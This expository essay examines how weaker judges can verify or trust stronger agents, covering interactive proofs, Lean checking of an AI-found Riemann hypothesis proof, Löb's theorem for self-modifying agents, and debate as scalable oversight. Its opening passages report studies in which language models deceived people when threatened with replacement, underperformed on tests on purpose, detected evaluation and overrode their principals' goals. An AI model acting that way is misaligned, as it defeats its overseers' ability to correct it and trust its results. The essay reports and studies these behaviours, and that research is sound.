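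Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar disagree in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026). They cite experiments in which language models pursued goals nobody had given them, or deceived people when threatened with replacement, and conclude that the economics of agency applies directly to AI systems. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero take a position in between in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but note that in controlled settings leading models have deliberately underperformed on tests and recognised when people were evaluating them. They also expect agents to work increasingly for different people and companies. An agent that faithfully serves a seller has different interests from the buyer, even if it has no goals of its own.

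Phelps and Ranson reported such a conflict in a small early experiment in 2023. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The more capable GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values from its training, while GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to what the principal could see. Two models are too few to show how capability affects the problem.

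Even if AI agents have interests, the usual remedies may not work on them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists and lawyers developed their theories around human agents, and groups the remedies into incentives set beforehand, monitoring during the work, and enforcement afterwards. Rauba and colleagues illustrate incentives with a gold miner whose effort the owner can't observe. Hard work raises the chance of a find worth $2,000 from one third to two thirds, and without a find the mine brings in $500. Without a bonus, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for each find makes hard work worthwhile if the extra effort costs the miner less than about $33, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

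The bonus works because the miner wants money and the owner can recognise gold. Most AI systems aren't paid, so their developers have to influence their aims through training instead. And an owner who can't tell gold from pyrite will reward the miner for pyrite, whether the miner is a person or a machine. Tomašev and colleagues therefore advise principals to consider, before delegating a task, how easily they can verify the result. A mathematical proof that a computer can check requires almost no trust in whoever wrote it, while open-ended research requires either a trustworthy agent or expensive oversight.

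## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

A child can check a completed sudoku without trusting the solver or following their reasoning. The child only has to confirm that the printed clues are still there and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. The rows, columns and boxes take 27 short checks, while a hard puzzle can take hours to solve. The checks work even if the solver guessed or copied the answer.

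A person can check a completed sudoku without following the reasoning that produced it, which is a counterexample to the pessimist's claim that judging a decision requires following the considerations behind it. Computer scientists have shown that, under the right conditions, a judge with modest abilities can even check the answers of an agent with unlimited ability and bad intentions.

### Checking a multiplication with random numbers

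An answer can sometimes be checked without redoing the work, even when that seems impossible. One example is multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. If both are 1,000 by 1,000, their product has a million entries, and each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so the ordinary method takes a billion. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product with far fewer multiplications.

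Suppose a contractor claims that A times B equals C. The judge does the following:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column *r* of random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*, and reject the claim if the two final columns differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so one check takes three million. A correct answer always passes. As a small example of a wrong answer, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the contractor writes 51 instead of 50.

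| Random column *r* | A times (B times *r*) | C times *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

Each check misses a wrong answer at most half the time. If an entry of C is wrong by *d*, the two final columns differ in that row by *d* times one entry of *r*, plus whatever the rest of the row contributes. Once the other coin tosses are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of that entry of *r*, 0 and 1, makes the difference zero. Twenty checks therefore miss an error less than once in a million times, and they take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the original billion.

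The contractor must not know *r* in advance, because anyone who knew it could construct a wrong answer that passes. The judge relies on a few coin tosses that the contractor cannot predict, and needs no particular insight into matrices.

### Short proofs and the class NP

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. One example is whether a sudoku of any size has a solution, because the solution is the proof. Another is whether some delivery route through 50 towns is shorter than 1,000 km, since anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route.

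The definition doesn't guarantee that a "no" answer is easy to check. If every route is longer than 1,000 km, the agent can't prove it by pointing to a single route, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for all such cases. A delivery firm can therefore easily check that a plan fits its budget, but may be unable to check that no better plan exists. This matters for judging decisions because experts often claim that an option is the best one, not merely good enough.

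### Testing a prover by hiding something from it

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, proposed letting the judge ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker judge, who can toss coins and choose questions accordingly. The procedure must have two properties:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the judge to accept it, always or with high probability.
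- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can get the judge to accept it, except with some small probability.

These are the judge's two rates again, but soundness covers every possible prover, including ones far more capable than any that exist. Zhou and colleagues' AI judges missed more errors when the solver was stronger. With a sound procedure, the limit on the judge's error rate stays the same however strong the prover is.

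The standard example is about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots turns one into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. To show that they differ, it would seem to have to rule out every relabelling, and for 100 dots there are about 10¹⁵⁸ of them. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this:

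1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The judge shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph that the judge started with.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled one matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, no matter how intelligent it is. A prover who falsely claims that the graphs differ passes twenty rounds less than once in a million attempts.

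The judge knows the right answer each time only because it made the choice itself, and it never learns how to tell the graphs apart. Someone who can't taste the difference between two wines could test a friend the same way, by secretly pouring one and asking which it is.

### How much a weak judge can check

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such conversations can settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of those questions, and IP is the class of claims that a judge with modest computing power and random coin flips can check by questioning a prover it does not trust. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player in some board game can force a win within 200 moves. A computer can go through the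 possible games one at a time without much memory, but it might need longer than the age of the universe.

The main idea already appears in the simpler problem of counting how many settings of some switches satisfy a rule. With two switches and the rule "at least one is on", the right count is 3. If *x* and *y* are 1 for on and 0 for off, the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy* gives 1 for a setting that satisfies the rule and 0 for one that doesn't.

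1. The prover claims that the total is 3, and sends a formula for the total with *x* left open: *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = *x* + 1.
2. The judge puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. The judge then picks a random number, say *x* = 5, for which the formula gives 6.
3. The prover must now justify the 6, and sends *f*(5, *y*) = 5 − 4*y*. The judge checks that *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 give 5 + 1 = 6, then picks *y* = 7 and gets −23.
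4. The judge works out *f*(5, 7) directly from the rule. It is 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so the judge accepts.

A prover who claims that the total is 4 has to start with a false formula, such as 2*x* + 1. The false and true formulas are different straight lines, so they cross at most once. Unless the judge happens to pick the point where they cross, the prover must then defend another false claim, here that the next total is 11 when it is really 6. This continues until the last step, where the judge can calculate the number without help. Thirty switches have about a billion settings, but the conversation takes only thirty rounds. If the judge draws each number from a range of a million, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 30 in a million.

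Shamir extended this from counting to games, where the claim is that some move exists for every reply the opponent could make. The coins are essential. A judge who asked predictable questions could check nothing outside NP, because the prover could write the whole conversation down in advance. (With two provers arguing against each other, a judge can manage without coins.)

The theorem guarantees that a weak judge could check the answer, but not that any real agent could find it. An honest prover still has to do the enormous calculation, which limits the theorem's practical use.

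### Is checking easier in general?

Nobody has proved that finding an answer is ever much harder than checking it in the way NP requires. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find a solution whenever it could quickly check one. Most specialists doubt that the two are equal. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents believed that P and NP differ. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the field, suspects that they are equal, but that this might never give anyone a usable method. Nobody has even proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

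This uncertainty doesn't weaken the judge's protection, because Freivalds' test and Shamir's theorem hold whether or not P equals NP. If P did equal NP, the judge could find the delivery route alone and would have less need of an expert.

People also disagree about whether the lesson carries over to ordinary work. The AI researcher Jan Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, which he gave as a reason for optimism about supervising AI systems. John Wentworth objected that people get this impression from NP, which by definition contains only questions with easily checked answers. For other questions, checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

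Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking easier than finding. But a judge can often choose what to accept. A company could refuse every program that comes without a proof that it stops. It would reject some good programs, which lowers the first of the judge's two rates, but it would not have to solve Turing's halting problem. So whether the agent can present its work in a form that is easy to check matters more than whether checking is easier in general.

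### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can write a formal proof, which a simple program can check step by step. The most widely used tool for this is Lean, whose small core program, the kernel, tests each step against fixed logical rules. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, could not be certain of one of his own proofs, which had "many moving parts", and asked Lean's users to check it, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported.

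A much bigger test of Lean came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on a single line. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

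Alpöge wrote a four-page note rather than a paper. It described the mathematics only in fragments and credited Claude with the decisive idea. A version in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Alpöge also admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument yet.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean's users went through them within about a day. On 21 November, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

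| Question | How Lean's users answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | They used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and all got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's definition. |
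| Is every step valid? | Lean's own kernel and several independently written ones checked the proof. |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reported a separate set of verification runs on the evening of the announcement in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files compiled without errors, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. One independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, both on large machines. Finding the proof took from 6 October to 16 November, according to Alpöge's timeline.

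Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming agent built on the same AI model that had helped write the proof. Nobody has to trust Claude's report of the result, because the programs and files are public, and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo and others repeated the main checks on different machines.

The kernels could also contain mistakes. In August 2026 Lean's developers had to explain faults in the official kernel, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses. The developers responded by adding more kernels, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that its rules never lead to a contradiction. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. If it is, the theory cannot prove its own consistency. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under close human supervision,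 and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A fault in the compiler could still let an error through, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language, Rust. A false proof would now have to exploit matching faults in several separately written programs, which is very unlikely.

Another proof of the same result, which appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement, shows how much the formal version helped. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. Lean's users needed about a day to settle whether a proof of 17 million lines was correct, while Conrad had spent months on the shorter one without settling it.

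### What the programs could not check

A kernel can check that an argument proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the statement. It would be worse if a definition accidentally excluded every zero of the zeta function that matters, because the "Riemann hypothesis" would then be trivially true and an AI system could prove it in a few lines.

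In this case the statement is short. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, where the function has no proper value, then the real part of *s* is ½. People read it and the definitions it uses, and confirmed that this is the classical hypothesis. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described the formal statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so the prover had no chance to shape the claim that others would judge its proof by.

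Few results have this advantage. In Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion among Lean's users, Timothy Chow pointed out that a famous conjecture is much easier to deal with than a lemma in somebody's preprint, where an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the written one. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

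Sometimes even a theorem's statement is too long to check easily. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked, since the theorem would probably have been false if they were wrong. That is decent evidence, but it doesn't give the certainty of checking a sudoku solution.

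A judge also should not assume that checking a formal proof in Lean verifies the explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof.

### Where the guarantee runs out

These methods need a claim that somebody can state exactly and an agent able to supply a checkable proof of it. The second requirement has become easier to meet. The engineers of seL4, a small and unusually secure core for operating systems, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and building it, according to Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*. Langley expects AI to take over much of this work, since nobody has to like or even read a proof as long as it exists and the statement is right. Anthropic reports that Claude produced the first complete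 computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. (The judge still needs a big enough computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory on the 13 million lines, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 500 gigabytes.)

Better provers help much less with claims that nobody can state exactly. Whether a patient should have a heart operation depends on how the patient feels about risk and pain, and on facts about that particular heart, and no list of axioms contains these. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a given load, but the proof doesn't apply if the lorries are heavier than the design assumed.

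Most practical decisions are like this, but many contain a part the judge can check. A client can add up the columns of a tax return without being able to tell whether a deduction is wise. Checking only the sums carries some risk, because an agent that wanted to mislead the client could get every sum right and put the mistake in the assumptions.

### Correct but not yet understood

Many mathematicians think that a certificate of correctness misses the purpose of their work. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, the text of which is in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called the race to do so harmful. They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem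 usually had to find a new idea to do it, and others then spent years simplifying that idea until students could learn it. Verdicts of true or false alone might not produce such ideas.

The Riemann proof, which came two months later, closely fitted that description. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last.

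Not every mathematician agreed with the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed, and that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups either. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) accepted the criticism of the companies but argued that the mathematical community had not put understanding first either, as its treatment of students showed.

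The complaint doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on it without following its proof. But Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people cannot simply request the answers they need from somebody else, because without understanding they often don't know what to ask. This is a serious difficulty for a weaker judge, because the guarantee applies only once someone has written down the right statement, and for the Riemann hypothesis that took people who knew the subject well.

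People may also come to understand a proof after they have accepted it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It passed all six kernels the next day (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein has also used AI models to draft a 265-page explanation in the style of classical number theory, which still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

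## Trusting a stronger reasoner without repeating its reasoning

A club chess player can predict the result of a game against a world champion without being able to predict the champion's moves. On the standard rating scale, a player rated 1,500 should score only about one point in 1,800 games against a champion rated 2,800. But even someone who guessed each of the champion's moves correctly half the time would get forty in a row less than once in a trillion games, and anyone who could reliably predict the moves could play like a champion.

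That forecast rests on past games, and a new player or program has none. When IBM's programmers first ran their chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, they didn't know which moves it would make. In *Vingean reflection*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) explains that they could still justify running it by reasoning about its search through possible continuations, which they knew aimed at winning positions and was good at finding them.

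*Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a mind whose decisions one can't work out in advance. The hardest case is an agent that designs its own, more capable successor. Vinge's principle implies that such an agent can't predict its successor's actions in detail, so Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that it must reason about the successor abstractly. Their paper, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), reviews attempts to make this abstract reasoning rigorous with formal proofs.

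### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. In the simplest version, an agent acts only after proving that the act will achieve its goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal theory, T, but finds proofs much faster. The agent would like to reason as follows:

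1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the act achieves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves in T is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

This argument never mentions a particular act, so it is exactly the kind of general reasoning the agent needs. The trouble is the second step. To use it, the agent must prove in T, for every sentence φ, that if T proves φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 what follows from such a proof. Löb's theorem covers any theory with a checkable list of axioms that includes basic arithmetic:

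If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

So a consistent theory T justifies inferring φ from "the successor proved φ" only when T can prove φ anyway. It cannot justify this for every sentence, because if T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence, L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences. The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

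1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L.
2. Checking a proof is simple arithmetic, so T also proves "T proves L".
3. Together these give a proof of φ in T, and by the assumption φ is then true.
4. So if T proves L, then φ. The first three steps use nothing beyond T, so T proves this conclusion. But the conclusion is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
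5. Since T really does prove L, the first two steps give an actual proof of φ.

An agent can get around the theorem by building a successor that uses a weaker theory. If ordinary arithmetic is level 0, level 1 adds the assumption that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0. The level 0 agent can't approve any successor that reasons as well as it does. Each successor must accept less mathematics than its predecessor, even if it has faster hardware.

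*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that a person who insisted on proving that an AI system's conclusions will always be true would face the same difficulty. The difficulty also affects many standard theories of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences like L, and proposes two that remain consistent.

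### Avoiding the loss of strength

One early fix used an endless sequence of theories, each supporting trust in the next, so that every generation has another theory to trust. With some technical adjustments, this avoids contradiction, but it can lead to what *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the *procrastination paradox*.

Suppose an agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button, on any day. Today's agent can press it or leave it to tomorrow's agent. Tomorrow's agent will only make a choice that it has proved leads to somebody pressing the button. Today's agent trusts such proofs, concludes that somebody will press the button, and waits. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way about the day after. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has a "proof" that somebody will.

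Fallenstein proposed a repair called parametric polymorphism, which adds an unspecified number, κ, to the theory. The agent aims to achieve its goal within κ steps, and accepts its successor's theorems with κ − 1 in place of κ. The successor uses the same theory, so the theory doesn't visibly weaken from one generation to the next. The deadline also prevents the agent from putting off its task forever. But the agent now proves only that its plans work for an unspecified number of steps, rather than for all time.

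Demski and Garrabrant add that such results cover only limited sorts of agent, for example one that looks for any plan that is good enough. An agent that wants the best plan has to compare possible successors, which requires estimating how well each would do.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Another approach gives up certainty. Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory containing arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a "loophole" in this theorem, by showing that a system of probabilities can nearly describe itself. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it can give probability 1 to the statement that it does so.

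The word "strictly" is what prevents a paradox. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 80%".

- If the agent gives G 70%, it is certain that its probability is below 80%. It should then be certain of G, not 70% confident.
- If it gives G 90%, it is certain that its probability is above 80%, and should give G no chance at all.
- If it gives G exactly 80%, it knows that its probability is between 79.9% and 80.1%, and can narrow this range as far as it likes. But it never learns whether the probability is below 80%, so it can consistently remain unsure about G.

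The agent therefore can't know its own opinions with perfect precision, which seems a minor limitation. A much bigger practical problem is that the construction shows suitable probabilities exist but gives no feasible way to compute them.

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that a computer could in principle run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it computes for longer. For example, the algorithm learns to give about a 10% chance that some distant digit of π is a 7, until it can work out the digit.

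The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a probability of 40% is a price of 40 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from these prices.

This requirement leads to trust in later beliefs. Suppose shares in a certain kind of statement cost 40 cents today but predictably cost 60 cents a month later. A trader could buy them, sell them a month later for a profit of 20 cents each, and do the same with the next batch, without limit. To prevent this, the algorithm must learn to raise the early price. Its current probabilities therefore come to match what it expects to believe later. More generally, for any probability *p*,

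P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

The symbol ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time. If the algorithm supposes that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it should now give φ at least 95%, even if it currently thinks φ improbable. This is close to total trust, the condition under which a principal should let a better-informed agent choose. (The exact theorem is slightly looser, so that the algorithm can disagree with its later self about sentences like G.)

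The earlier self doesn't repeat the later self's calculations or need to prove them sound. It also avoids Löb's theorem by never claiming to know that its mathematics is consistent. For any particular computation, it learns to expect that the computation won't derive a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic, but it remains uncertain whether the axioms are consistent in general.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The result also covers only a later self that uses the same method as the earlier one and sees the same growing list of theorems. Doctors or unfamiliar AI systems may use a different method and may not report what they believe. Demski and Garrabrant similarly distinguish trusting one's future self from building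 another agent, which also requires giving that agent the right values.

### Agents that maximise expected value

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected value has no reason to rewrite its own later decisions. In outline, the agent knows that its later self will choose whatever then looks best, and forcing a choice in advance can do no better. It can therefore leave the choice alone without knowing what it will be.

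The assumptions are strong. Each rewrite can change only one response to one situation, and the agent can't be rewarded or punished for how it thinks. The agent must also value its later choice as highly as it would if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A champion usually expects to find a good move but can't say exactly how good it will be. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this last assumption by allowing an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

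### Whether anyone needs a blanket proof

Löb's theorem rules out one kind of assurance, a proof within a theory that everything the theory proves is true. People rarely have such a proof and seldom notice its absence. Deep Blue's programmers had no proof that it would win. Lean's users accept the con-leche kernel although its proof of correctness assumes that set theory is consistent. The assumption is reasonable because mathematicians have used set theory heavily for about a century without finding a contradiction.

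Fallenstein and Soares considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time, though they thought real agents were unlikely to work entirely by proof. In a document on the website of its funder, Open Philanthropy, MIRI likewise wrote that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do.

The best reason to want something close to proof is that small risks add up over many generations. If each change to an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its aims, the aims will almost certainly survive a thousand changes, but have only a 37% chance of surviving a million and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million. Ordinary confidence may be enough for a company that replaces its software once a year, but not for a program that rewrites itself every second. Even with a proof, the model it relies on could be wrong.

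It is also unclear how much Löb's theorem restricts agents that can handle only short proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a version of this as an open problem. If an agent has a proof of a given length that "if T proves φ, then φ", how long is the shortest proof of φ? An answer would help show when the theorem affects agents with limited time and memory.

### Approving one change at a time

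An agent that can't endorse all of its successor's proofs in advance can still check each one when it arrives. Amin proposes this for programs that modify themselves in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Each modification must come with a proof, which makes it possible to guarantee properties of the whole system even as its code changes.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the agent can propose any program at all. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that must accept or reject every proposed change. They construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help, because even a randomized gate can't keep its error rate at or below one third on every proposal. A gate can reject every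 bad change, but only if it also rejects some good ones.

Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can perfectly decide a more limited question, such as which of a finite list of programs scores best within a fixed running time. But that score may not measure what people care about. They construct a series of changes that each raise the limited score and lower the true one, so a gate that judges the limited score perfectly would approve them all.

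## Letting capable agents argue before a weaker judge

A judge who cannot check a long piece of work may still be able to check one step, if somebody points to the right one. The person best able to find an expert's mistake is usually another expert, and a rival who gains by finding one has a reason to look hard. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used this idea to suggest how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, so that one wins and the other loses.

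Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge now only has to find out whether Bob is right about the express service, rather than compare everything about the two places. This works only if the debaters stick to a single line of argument, so if Alice drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii, the judge should rule for Bob.

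Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two others. In one, developers train a model on answers pieced together from the answers to easier questions. In the other, they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In both, the judge gets no help from an opponent.

### Finding one false addition

For example, an opponent can help a judge check a long sum. Suppose Alice claims that payments of $17, $42, $8, $31, $25, $60, $13 and $9 add up to $215, when the real total is $205. The judge can add two numbers but has no time to add the whole list, so Alice has to split each disputed total into two subtotals, and her opponent, Bob, says which one is wrong.

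| Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | What the judge checks | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight make 215 | First four make 98, last four make 117 | 98 + 117 = 215, as claimed | The last four |
| The last four make 117 | 25 and 60 make 95, 13 and 9 make 22 | 95 + 22 = 117, as claimed | 25 and 60 |
| 25 and 60 make 95 | | 25 + 60 = 85, so Alice loses | |

Two true parts can't add up to a false total, so at every stage at least one part must be false. Alice can choose where to hide the extra $10, but eventually has to defend an incorrect sum of two numbers that the judge can see. If the total had been right, Alice could have given true figures throughout, and Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

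The judge did three additions instead of seven. With 1,048,576 payments, the judge would need only 20 additions, because each round halves the list. But Bob still has to be able to add up the whole list to know which half to dispute.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below a huge number. They also prove a general theorem about judges with modest computing power. An adviser who gives such a judge an answer and its evidence can convince it only about questions in NP, the ones with short proofs. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, such as who wins a long board game.

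Shamir showed that a judge who asks a single prover random questions can also decide any problem in PSPACE. But his method turns the prover's claim into algebra, so the claim must be defined exactly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem fails when the calculation relies on a black box such as human judgment. Debate still works in that case because the last disputed step can be a question for a person, such as whether one sentence of a contract is ambiguous.

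The judge may have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation and Bob names one step as wrong. If the calculation has about a million yes-or-no steps, Bob needs 20 bits to name one. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the step's two inputs and its result.

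All these theorems assume that Bob finds the flaw whenever there is one and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues' main assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as something to test, and it may be false.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Bob can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that Bob's range still contains the factor is one in a million.

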